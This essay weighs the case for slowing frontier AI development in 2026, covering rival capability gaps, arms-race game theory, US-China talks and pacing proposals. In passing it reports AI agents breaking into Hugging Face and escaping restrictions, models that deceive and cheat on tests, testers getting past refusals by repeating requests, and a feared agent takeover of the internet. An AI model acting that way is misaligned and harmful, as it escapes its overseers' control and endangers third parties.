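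Open-weight models are further back. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. On cyberattacks, AISI found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On AISI's 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

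AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. This is weaker evidence, because AISI had few such networks and they contained no active defenders. By October, Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so it's hard to say whether the gap is still closing.

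These figures may understate the gap. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that they usually measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. Epoch compares its 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to close. A follower that improved at OpenAI's pace would therefore need about twice the four months that Epoch's figure suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

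General benchmarks can also make a developer look closer to the frontier in dangerous abilities than it is. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks, they found it significantly below the newest frontier models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is better evidence about Amodei's claim than the general benchmarks, because it tested cyber capabilities directly.

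So rivals, who may or may not be less careful, are close enough for a delay to matter. A frontier company would very probably lose its place if it stopped for a year, but might not if it stopped for a month.

### Whether the rivals are less careful

Developers of open-weight models do much less to prevent misuse. Kimi K3 helped testers develop exploits and carry out offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by repeating the request. Even a developer that tries harder loses most control once it releases the weights. It can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away.

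This can do harm. Programmers who fix a security flaw in a browser may publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

But Conjecture feared that people would lose control of an AI system, and a developer's policy on misuse is poor evidence of whether it can prevent that. The best-documented loss of control in 2026 happened at OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A less careful company might have handled its agents worse or never noticed the problem. We can't tell, because no outside investigators have published a comparable report on a Chinese developer.

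Closed companies also differ from each other, and each has reasons to think well of itself. A company that says it must win because its rivals are careless should be able to name something it does that they don't and show that this reduces the risk of catastrophe. Blocking more requests for help with hacking would show that it is better at preventing hacking.

### How leaders pull their rivals along

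Some of the rivals are close because they follow the leaders. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe how, after ChatGPT came out, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening at home, and laboratories scrambled to build their own models. China had adopted a national AI plan five years earlier, so its developers would surely have made progress anyway. But ChatGPT showed them which kind of system to build and gave them a reason to hurry.

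Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two ways for followers to gain from a leader's work, one of which is to reproduce an innovation, as DeepSeek and others did after o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Followers can also train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Distillation lets a follower get close to the leader's general abilities with several times less computing power, according to a guess in Epoch's essay.

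This probably isn't enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power, which is roughly the position of many Chinese and open-weight developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Companies with more computing power can also run more experiments, and they too can copy other people's ideas.

When a leader slows down, a follower can catch up at something like its usual speed by copying, but to go further it has to make its own discoveries. A Chinese rival might therefore draw level with a leader that paused for six months, but it probably wouldn't get six months ahead. Another American company with just as many chips and researchers could pull ahead, because it can keep making discoveries by itself.

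A company that sincerely wants a lead for the sake of safety can also lengthen it without going faster. It could publish less about its methods, protect its weights, and keep its strongest model from customers who might train on the outputs. Withholding the model would cost the company revenue it needs to buy computing power for the next one, but selling access helps rivals catch up.

### Whether a leader can be trusted to spend its lead

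In the comments under Conjecture's post, Christiano said he expected Anthropic to do good, though he thought OpenAI was "probably net bad" for safety. His reasons were that Anthropic sped AI up much less and had a more credible claim to be safer than the alternatives. He didn't think the case against OpenAI was obvious, but he added that people alive today probably wouldn't choose its course either.

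He also said he wouldn't carry out Anthropic's plan himself. Conjecture asked why not, if he expected it to do good. His reply to the post had mentioned broader moral intuitions. The position is coherent, since a person can think someone else's gamble is a good one and still be unwilling to take it with other people's lives. A newcomer to AI safety complained that the reasoning behind the plan was "completely illegible" from outside. The newcomer could see only a company building systems like ChatGPT and doing some safety research.

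Christiano was judging Anthropic when it was a small company behind OpenAI. By March 2026 it was first in Arena's ranking of models, so it is much harder to argue that it hardly speeds anything up. It may also have more influence over safety than it did in 2023. But a company gets that influence by being near the front, where it also accelerates AI most, so as Anthropic succeeds, it becomes difficult for both of Christiano's reasons for preferring it to be true.

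Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

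This makes some sense. A company that is level with a careless rival can't improve safety much by stopping alone, and the old promise might have required it to give up its influence for nothing. But the change makes Anthropic's caution depend on how fast its competitors move. First place on Epoch's index usually lasts about seven weeks, so the company may seldom have a lead it considers significant, and outsiders can't check whether it does because they don't see its or its competitors' unreleased models. If every company adopted the same rule, none would pause when the race was close, which is when the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues takes the fewest precautions.

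Companies do sometimes give up time. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It did both after serious problems with its own models, not because it had decided in advance to use its lead for safety, but they do show that a leading company can stop briefly without falling out of the race. Two weeks is less than a third of the time a company typically stays in first place, so a company's claim that it can't spare even that much is plausible only if the race is extraordinarily close.

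### Whether it is an arms race at all

Grace argued that an arms race, in which building is the best choice whatever the other side does, may be the wrong model for AI development, though people often assume it. In her example of an arms race, two players each have 10 units of wealth. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds more than the other takes everything the other has. In a second game, if either player builds, both certainly lose everything. In a third, building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything and a 50 percent chance of leading to the usual arms race. The table shows a player's average gain or loss.

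| Who builds | Arms race | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is always your best choice, and when destruction is certain it never is, even if the other player is building. In the third game, your best choice is to match the other player. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start building, but if the other builds, you lose less by building too.

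With these payoffs, building alone is worthwhile if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent. But the payoffs make human extinction no worse than losing your wealth to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance is below about 8 percent. According to Grace, the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. So whether AI is an arms race depends on how likely extinction is and how bad it would be, and reasonable people disagree about both.

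As in the game about recursive self-improvement, a player whose rival is already building has to consider whether joining in adds to the danger. Suppose the harm is 10 from losing to the rival, 100 from extinction, and 1 from building, and the rival's project has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Staying out then has an expected harm of 55 (50 from extinction and 5 from losing). Joining removes the risk of losing to the rival, so its expected harm is 51 if it adds no danger. Staying out is better if joining raises the chance of extinction by more than 4 percentage points, which a second developer in a hurry could easily do.

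Grace also built a model in which you and a rival each divide your effort between speed and safety. She chose numbers that seem to favour racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed and might use a victory badly. If you put everything into safety, you can't win, but half of your safety work also protects the rival's system. In the model, going as slowly as possible is still your best choice, because making the likely winner half as safe as it could be is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety work.

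This depends heavily on whether the rival uses your work. Grace's friends objected that it might not, and that the winner's values matter too, since a rival that won could impose a badly thought-out vision of the future on everyone. Companies have widely adopted RLHF, which also made their products better, but they have less reason to adopt a safety method that only makes their models slower or more expensive. Grace admitted that her models were flawed and claimed only that the right speed isn't obvious, but that is enough to undermine the claim that having a rival settles the matter.

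However, her games are a weaker answer to the other side when players disagree about the danger, because each acts on its own estimate. A developer who believes the risk is 1 percent will build, even if everyone else thinks it is 50 percent. A worried developer then faces a rival who really is racing, and has to decide whether joining the race would help.

### The United States and China

American executives who cite China as the reason for hurrying are usually in a much closer race with other American companies. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. First place on Epoch's index typically lasts seven weeks. If one American company stopped for three months, it would probably lose its place to another American company rather than a Chinese one.

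The United States as a whole could delay for longer. On these figures, its companies could together stop for a few months and probably stay ahead, but no single company can make that choice for the others. China's shortage of advanced chips may give American companies longer. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, as suggesting that the gap with America "is actually widening". According to Epoch's essay, the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but the longer term is much less certain, since China could make more of its own chips. The seven-month average also depends on American companies continuing to advance, so a pause of a year or more without Chinese participation could well lose them the lead.

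American politicians rarely make these distinctions. President Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have both cited competition with China in the debate over slowing down. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. Competition with China is a good reason to reject a long American pause that China ignores, but a much weaker reason to reject a short pause or one that both countries join.

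American calls for a slowdown have also met criticism in China. China has reason to be suspicious, because America would keep its lead if everyone slowed down equally. Chinese developers might accept such a slowdown only if they gained something in return, such as access to safety methods or a say in the rules.

Americans often argue that the United States would gladly slow down but can't because China would race ahead. If that is true, Grace noted, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, since it could propose that both slow down and expect America to agree. She also doubted that countries are as isolated from each other as people imply when they talk of a race. Very different countries have all held back from cloning people or editing babies' genes, and as far as she knew they did so without any explicit agreement. China even imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.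 These cases are only mildly encouraging, because AI offers far larger and quicker profits than cloning or gene editing.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government promised to slow down. But in Grace's third game, a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back too, and governments can't form that expectation without talking to each other and having a way to check what they are told.

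## What going slower would mean, and what it would cost

Even if the US and China trusted each other, they would still have to decide what to agree to. "Slowing down" could mean several policies, each with different downsides. Going as fast as possible is unjustifiable only if at least one of these policies would be better.

### Kinds of slowdown

A general pause temporarily stops a whole class of work, regardless of what is known about particular models. In March 2023 an open letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and Altman didn't, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

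A stop triggered by failed tests applies only to the model that failed and lasts until its developer fixes the fault. OpenAI did something like this when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Pacing limits how fast frontier AI advances but doesn't halt it. A developer might finish a model, study it for two months, and only then use it to help build the next one.

Differential development means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. For example, a company could move chips from training a stronger model to finding flaws in hospital software, and it might do just as much work as before. In one week of July, about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety, so the company could double that share by cutting the computing power for its other AI research by about 6 percent.

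| | One company acting alone | All companies together |
|---|---|---|
| General pause | Loses its place if the pause outlasts its lead | Need proof that nobody is training in secret |
| Stop after failed tests | Has to obey its own tests even when a rival is close | Need the same tests and pass marks |
| Pacing | Spends part of its lead on every model | Need a common speed limit and legal permission to agree on one |
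| Differential development | Pays for protection that its rivals also enjoy | Have to agree on which work is protective |

Differential development, which means advancing protective work ahead of dangerous work, is the option that burdens a single company least, but the line between the two kinds of work is often unclear. For example, a program that finds software flaws is as useful to people who want to exploit them as to people who want to fix them.

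Who imposes the slowdown also matters. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead. Nobody has to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up, though he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but officials may keep it going after it stops being useful. An international ban would leave nowhere for the work to continue, so he thinks it is the most likely to become permanent.

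### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their reason was that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up AI development.

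Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. Endorsing it required little of them, because the signatories weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. But it was sensible to make the request early, because inspectors will need equipment, legal powers and practice to tell whether a distant data centre is training a model, and governments can't put these in place at short notice.

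After the break-in, Altman sounded less sure that speed was good than he had earlier. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to build defenses against new capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes the remark.

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that building AI too fast "is reckless", the word Conjecture had used three and a half years earlier, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such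 a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
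3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to check but doesn't slow development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists on the condition that China must not overtake the United States during the third step, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

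Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. He wrote that studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

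He has a point about 2023, because researchers couldn't have studied anything like the July attack then. But he also wants the time for public debate about how society uses AI, and voters and legislators could have started that debate with GPT-4. They might have had rules ready by 2026.

Amodei doesn't put a number on "greatly reduce". According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would spend the time on better monitoring and containment, alignment, better tests, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. All four are plausible uses of a year. Gan's scenario, in which safety work needed at least 17 months of a company's entire computing power, falls within Amodei's range. But nobody has shown that a year or two would be enough, and a company can run out of time before finishing any of them.

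### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The pause lasted a little over two weeks, but the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September, after another agent had got around its restrictions, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It later said it had done this "at a real competitive cost" (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). In a Turkish report on OpenAI's essay of 30 November, Webtekno said it was unclear whether the September pause had ended (*OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*).

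Anthropic announced its own measures the same day. It had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. It had also held back full internal use of one frontier model and stopped releasing new ones to the public. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the pretraining delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

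*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. First place on Epoch's index typically lasts about seven weeks, so by that standard he is right. But if the danger he described in September was 6 to 12 months away, six weeks adds only about an eighth to a quarter to the time available. A company that delays pretraining can also still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning and better tools, so frontier progress may be delayed by less than six weeks.

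For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, so this is a small example of differential development. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would prevent runaway self-improvement and give people time to study each model.

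The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticized Amodei's proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he thinks the driver has to stop. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he corrected this to 85.

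A waiting period slows research by less than its length, because the company's older models go on helping. Suppose the new model would make research *k* times as fast as it is with the old one. A wait of *W* days then delays the next model by

W × (1 − 1/k) days.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even if the newest model provided all of that help, so that *k* was 2, a 14-day wait would delay progress by seven days. Häggström assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the critical level. Over six generations, the 14-day waits would add 42 days in total, and Amodei's waits of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months.

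The rule causes more delay as self-improvement gets faster. If a new model made research ten times as fast, a 14-day wait would delay progress by almost 13 days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 81. So Häggström is right that Anthropic's version hardly slows anything now, but the longer version could matter a great deal in the situation it was designed for.

### How much slower is slow enough

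In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He asks instead for laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of dice, since developers can change the odds by how they work. This responds to the view that speed and care make no difference, but if care improves the odds and takes time, it is also an argument against hurrying.

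Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing.

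Lifland and Amodei mainly disagree about how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, American companies might find most of that time without China's help. If it takes ten years, a national speed limit only changes who causes the disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. Lifland's "many years" is a judgment too. But slowing down for too short a time is the worse mistake, because nobody can go back and correct it, whereas a government can end a slowdown that proves unnecessary.

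### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose wrote the best-known case against a pause, *AI pause will likely backfire*, in 2023, when she worked at EleutherAI. She argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, and that its supporters should carry the burden of proof because governments don't pause most new technologies. One commenter answered that most technologies have essentially no chance of causing a catastrophe. That refutes the comparison with other technologies, but a pause could still do more harm than good.

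Her most original argument is that alignment research would get worse if researchers were confined to GPT-4 and weaker models. She predicted another "winter", in which false but plausible ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them. She thought some of the field's theory from before large language models had been actively misleading, including the analogy between training a model and natural selection.

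This objection was strong in 2023, for much the same reason Amodei gave at the time for rejecting a slowdown. It is weaker now because a pause on stronger models would still let researchers experiment on existing ones, which already deceive people, cheat on tests and organise attacks.

Belrose also expected a pause to build up an overhang and end in a sudden jump. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the 2023 debate, describes this as replacing gradual progress with sudden progress. Governments could prevent much of this jump by controlling how a pause ends. If available computing power had grown fourfold during the pause, for example, they could let developers double the size of their training runs, then study the results for six months before allowing a second doubling. But the rules would have to hold when everyone is most eager to resume work, and they wouldn't limit gains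 from better algorithms.

She also thought that research would move underground or to countries with looser rules. This objection applies most strongly to a pause by one careful company, and much less to a short pause by all American companies, since Chinese developers are several months behind. For a long pause, only an agreement that includes China would answer it.

Belrose thought such an agreement highly unlikely. When a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* defended a national pause as a stop-gap until a global one, she replied that calling it a stop-gap doesn't mean a global pause will follow. That is fair, and Lifland's plan depends on the hope that one will, but he at least says what he would do if the negotiations failed.

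Belrose opposed even an effective global pause, fearing that a world authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. How serious this danger is depends on what the authority has to monitor. The largest training runs need enormous buildings full of rare chips, and Bostrom suggests that inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle during a short pause. Enforcing a ban for decades would be much more intrusive, because as hardware improved, dangerous training might fit on ordinary computers, and inspectors would then have to look inside homes and offices. Belrose's objection therefore carries much more weight against a permanent ban than against a pause of a year.

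Part of her case rested on optimism about alignment. She pointed out that developers can read and change every weight in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. But developers can read all those weights without knowing how the network will behave. OpenAI had access to all the weights of its agents and still learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended.

### The lives a delay would cost

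About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI could cure disease and reverse ageing, some of the people who died during a delay would otherwise have lived. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The simplest calculation makes the most generous assumption about AI, that it would end all death on the day it arrived. A delay of one year would then cost the lives of

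60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percent

of the people alive now. Extinction would kill all of them, so cutting its probability by 0.73 percentage points saves as many of these people, on average, as the delay kills. A year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than that.

For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, the lowest figure Conjecture had in mind, a one-year delay is worthwhile if the year's work would remove about a fourteenth of that risk. If Amodei's two years halved a 10 percent risk, the delay would lose 1.5 percentage points of present lives and save 5. If the risk was only 2 percent, halving it would save 1 point, and the delay would lose more present lives than it saved.

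The threshold falls if AI would prevent fewer deaths. If AI prevents a share *a* of deaths, the threshold is 0.73 × *a*. AI might never prevent some deaths, and ordinary medicine might prevent others by the time AI could. The years of trials that new medicines need don't by themselves lower the threshold, because a year's delay to AI also delays the trials by a year.

It falls much further if future generations count. Extinction would prevent everyone who might live later from existing, while a year's delay hardly affects how many of them there will be. If extinction costs *F* future lives for every person alive today, the threshold becomes

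0.73 × a ÷ (1 + F) percentage points.

| Deaths that AI would prevent | Only present people count | 9 future people for each present one | 99 future people for each present one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 points | 0.073 points | 0.0073 points |
| Half | 0.37 points | 0.037 points | 0.0037 points |
| A tenth | 0.073 points | 0.0073 points | 0.0007 points |

Some philosophers think we can't wrong people by failing to create them, so they would use only the second column. But humanity could last for many thousands of generations, so anyone who gives future people even a little weight would use a column far to the right. For people who do give them weight, deaths from disease are a reason to work quickly on medicine but hardly a reason to accept a greater risk of extinction.

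Rushing can also delay the benefits of AI, even if it doesn't kill everyone. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, and his death set the whole field back for years. A serious AI disaster could lead governments to ban the technology for much longer. If hurrying brings cures forward by one year but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a 20-year ban, patients will on average get them a year later than they would have without hurrying.

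### Bostrom's risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends moving quite fast. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will die without it.

In his simplest model people have 40 more years to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and gives everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

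(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. These startling numbers compare launching now with never launching. They don't apply to a developer who could wait a year, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait.

He assumes a yearly death rate of *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The risk starts at *p*₀ and safety work reduces it at a rate *r*. The best time to launch is then after

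(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] years.

If the risk starts at 20 percent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the best delay under the formula is about eight months. In most of his cases it is no more than a few years. Waiting is pointless if safety work progresses very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very fast.

The eight-month figure depends on a death rate that is too high for the near future. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent a year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged and won't die for decades. With a rate of 0.73 percent, the same formula gives an optimal delay of nearly 12 years. In practice the best delay would be a little shorter, since the people waiting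 would age and their death rate would rise. The correction removes much of the urgency from his argument, though his comparison with never launching still holds.

People's interests also conflict. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has less than a 0.1 percent chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay is good for them if it reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone aged 80 has about a 5 percent chance of dying within a year, so the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 5 points to be good for them. Bostrom notes that a policy giving extra weight to people who are badly off, including the old and sick, would favour an earlier launch. But a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for the 20-year-old too, whereas Bostrom's heart patient chooses surgery only for himself.

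In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research speeds up sharply once developers have a system capable of AGI to study. He therefore advises getting to that capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He would base the length of the pause on test results. But in his model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 percent of the time, so a pass barely distinguishes it from a system with a 10 percent chance. Repeated tests mostly pick out the systems that are clearly terrible.

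This advice supports a stop triggered by tests, but it is risky for a developer that doesn't know when it has reached the point where it should slow down. In the model, all the danger comes at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The developer also has to be able to stop. Bostrom expects leaders to have more choice about the final pause than about the date of AGI, but the leading company can wait only as long as its lead lasts, and it will have been racing its competitors until then.

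In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the argument for accelerating "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic worried that people would quote the surgery metaphor as a general case for speed, even though the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would defend the interests of existing people only as one part of ethics that deserves its own analysis. He also says in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy, so anyone who uses it to justify a race still has to address the problems it leaves out.

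### What else could go wrong in the meantime

While the world waits for safer AI, it could suffer a nuclear war or a severe pandemic that superintelligence might have helped to prevent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. If the only goal is humanity's survival, it makes sense to keep waiting as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than the year adds in other risks.

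Suppose other dangers carry a 0.2 percent chance of extinction each year, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk. If the AI risk is 20 percent, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points and adds 0.2 points of risk from other dangers, so waiting is clearly right. Once the AI risk has fallen to about 2 percent, the reduction no longer exceeds the added risk. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept. He also warned that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques might just lead them to launch sooner.

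Bostrom's model is meant to show when developers should stop waiting, and it offers little support for going as fast as possible while the risk is still high. But he also points out dangers in waiting. A pause would prolong the period in which people can misuse today's models without better models to help defend against it, and AI just short of AGI might make weapons and wars more dangerous.

Politics could also get worse during a delay, so that superintelligence arrives during a war or under leaders who are less willing to cooperate. Or the United States and China might have learned to inspect each other's data centres by then. Nobody can say which is more likely, so geopolitics is a weak reason to reject a delay, though it is a reason to use one for diplomacy. Campaigning for a slowdown can also do damage. Bostrom warns that it could intensify competition between countries by showing how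 strategically important AI is. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warnings could lose credibility. And a pause that came too early and seemed pointless could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help.

### Whether the companies want protection

A company that is already ahead may have selfish reasons to want everyone to slow down. Amodei published his first essay shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Alberto (2026) notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that one reading of it was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". Alberto also quotes China's state-run *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to keep China down. Earlier in the year Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had advised policymakers to listen to Amodei but remain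 sceptical, because he has "significant skin in the game".

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed only at frontier companies would favour those companies. He said they have the lawyers to shape the rules and could use the rules to keep newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would have power over it.

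Some of Amodei's proposals deserve more suspicion than others. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a company with billions in revenue very little, but they could keep a newcomer from reaching the frontier. A speed limit on the most capable models would hold back the leaders and let others catch up, so Anthropic would lose more from it than a small competitor would. The limited antitrust exemptions Amodei wants need the closest scrutiny, because rivals that agree to hold back a product are acting as a cartel. A public agency could set and publish the limits so that companies don't have to settle them in private.

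Webtekno points out that OpenAI's 30 November essay proposed limits on superintelligence but no way to enforce them, which would let a company take credit for restraint while remaining free to exceed the limits.

Selfish motives wouldn't make the arguments for slowing down wrong, but they do affect how far to trust a company's account of its sacrifices. Anthropic delayed a model when no law required it to, and a company interested only in protection had little reason to do that. But the delay was a real sacrifice only if the model would otherwise have been ready for pretraining in November, and only people inside Anthropic know whether it would have been.
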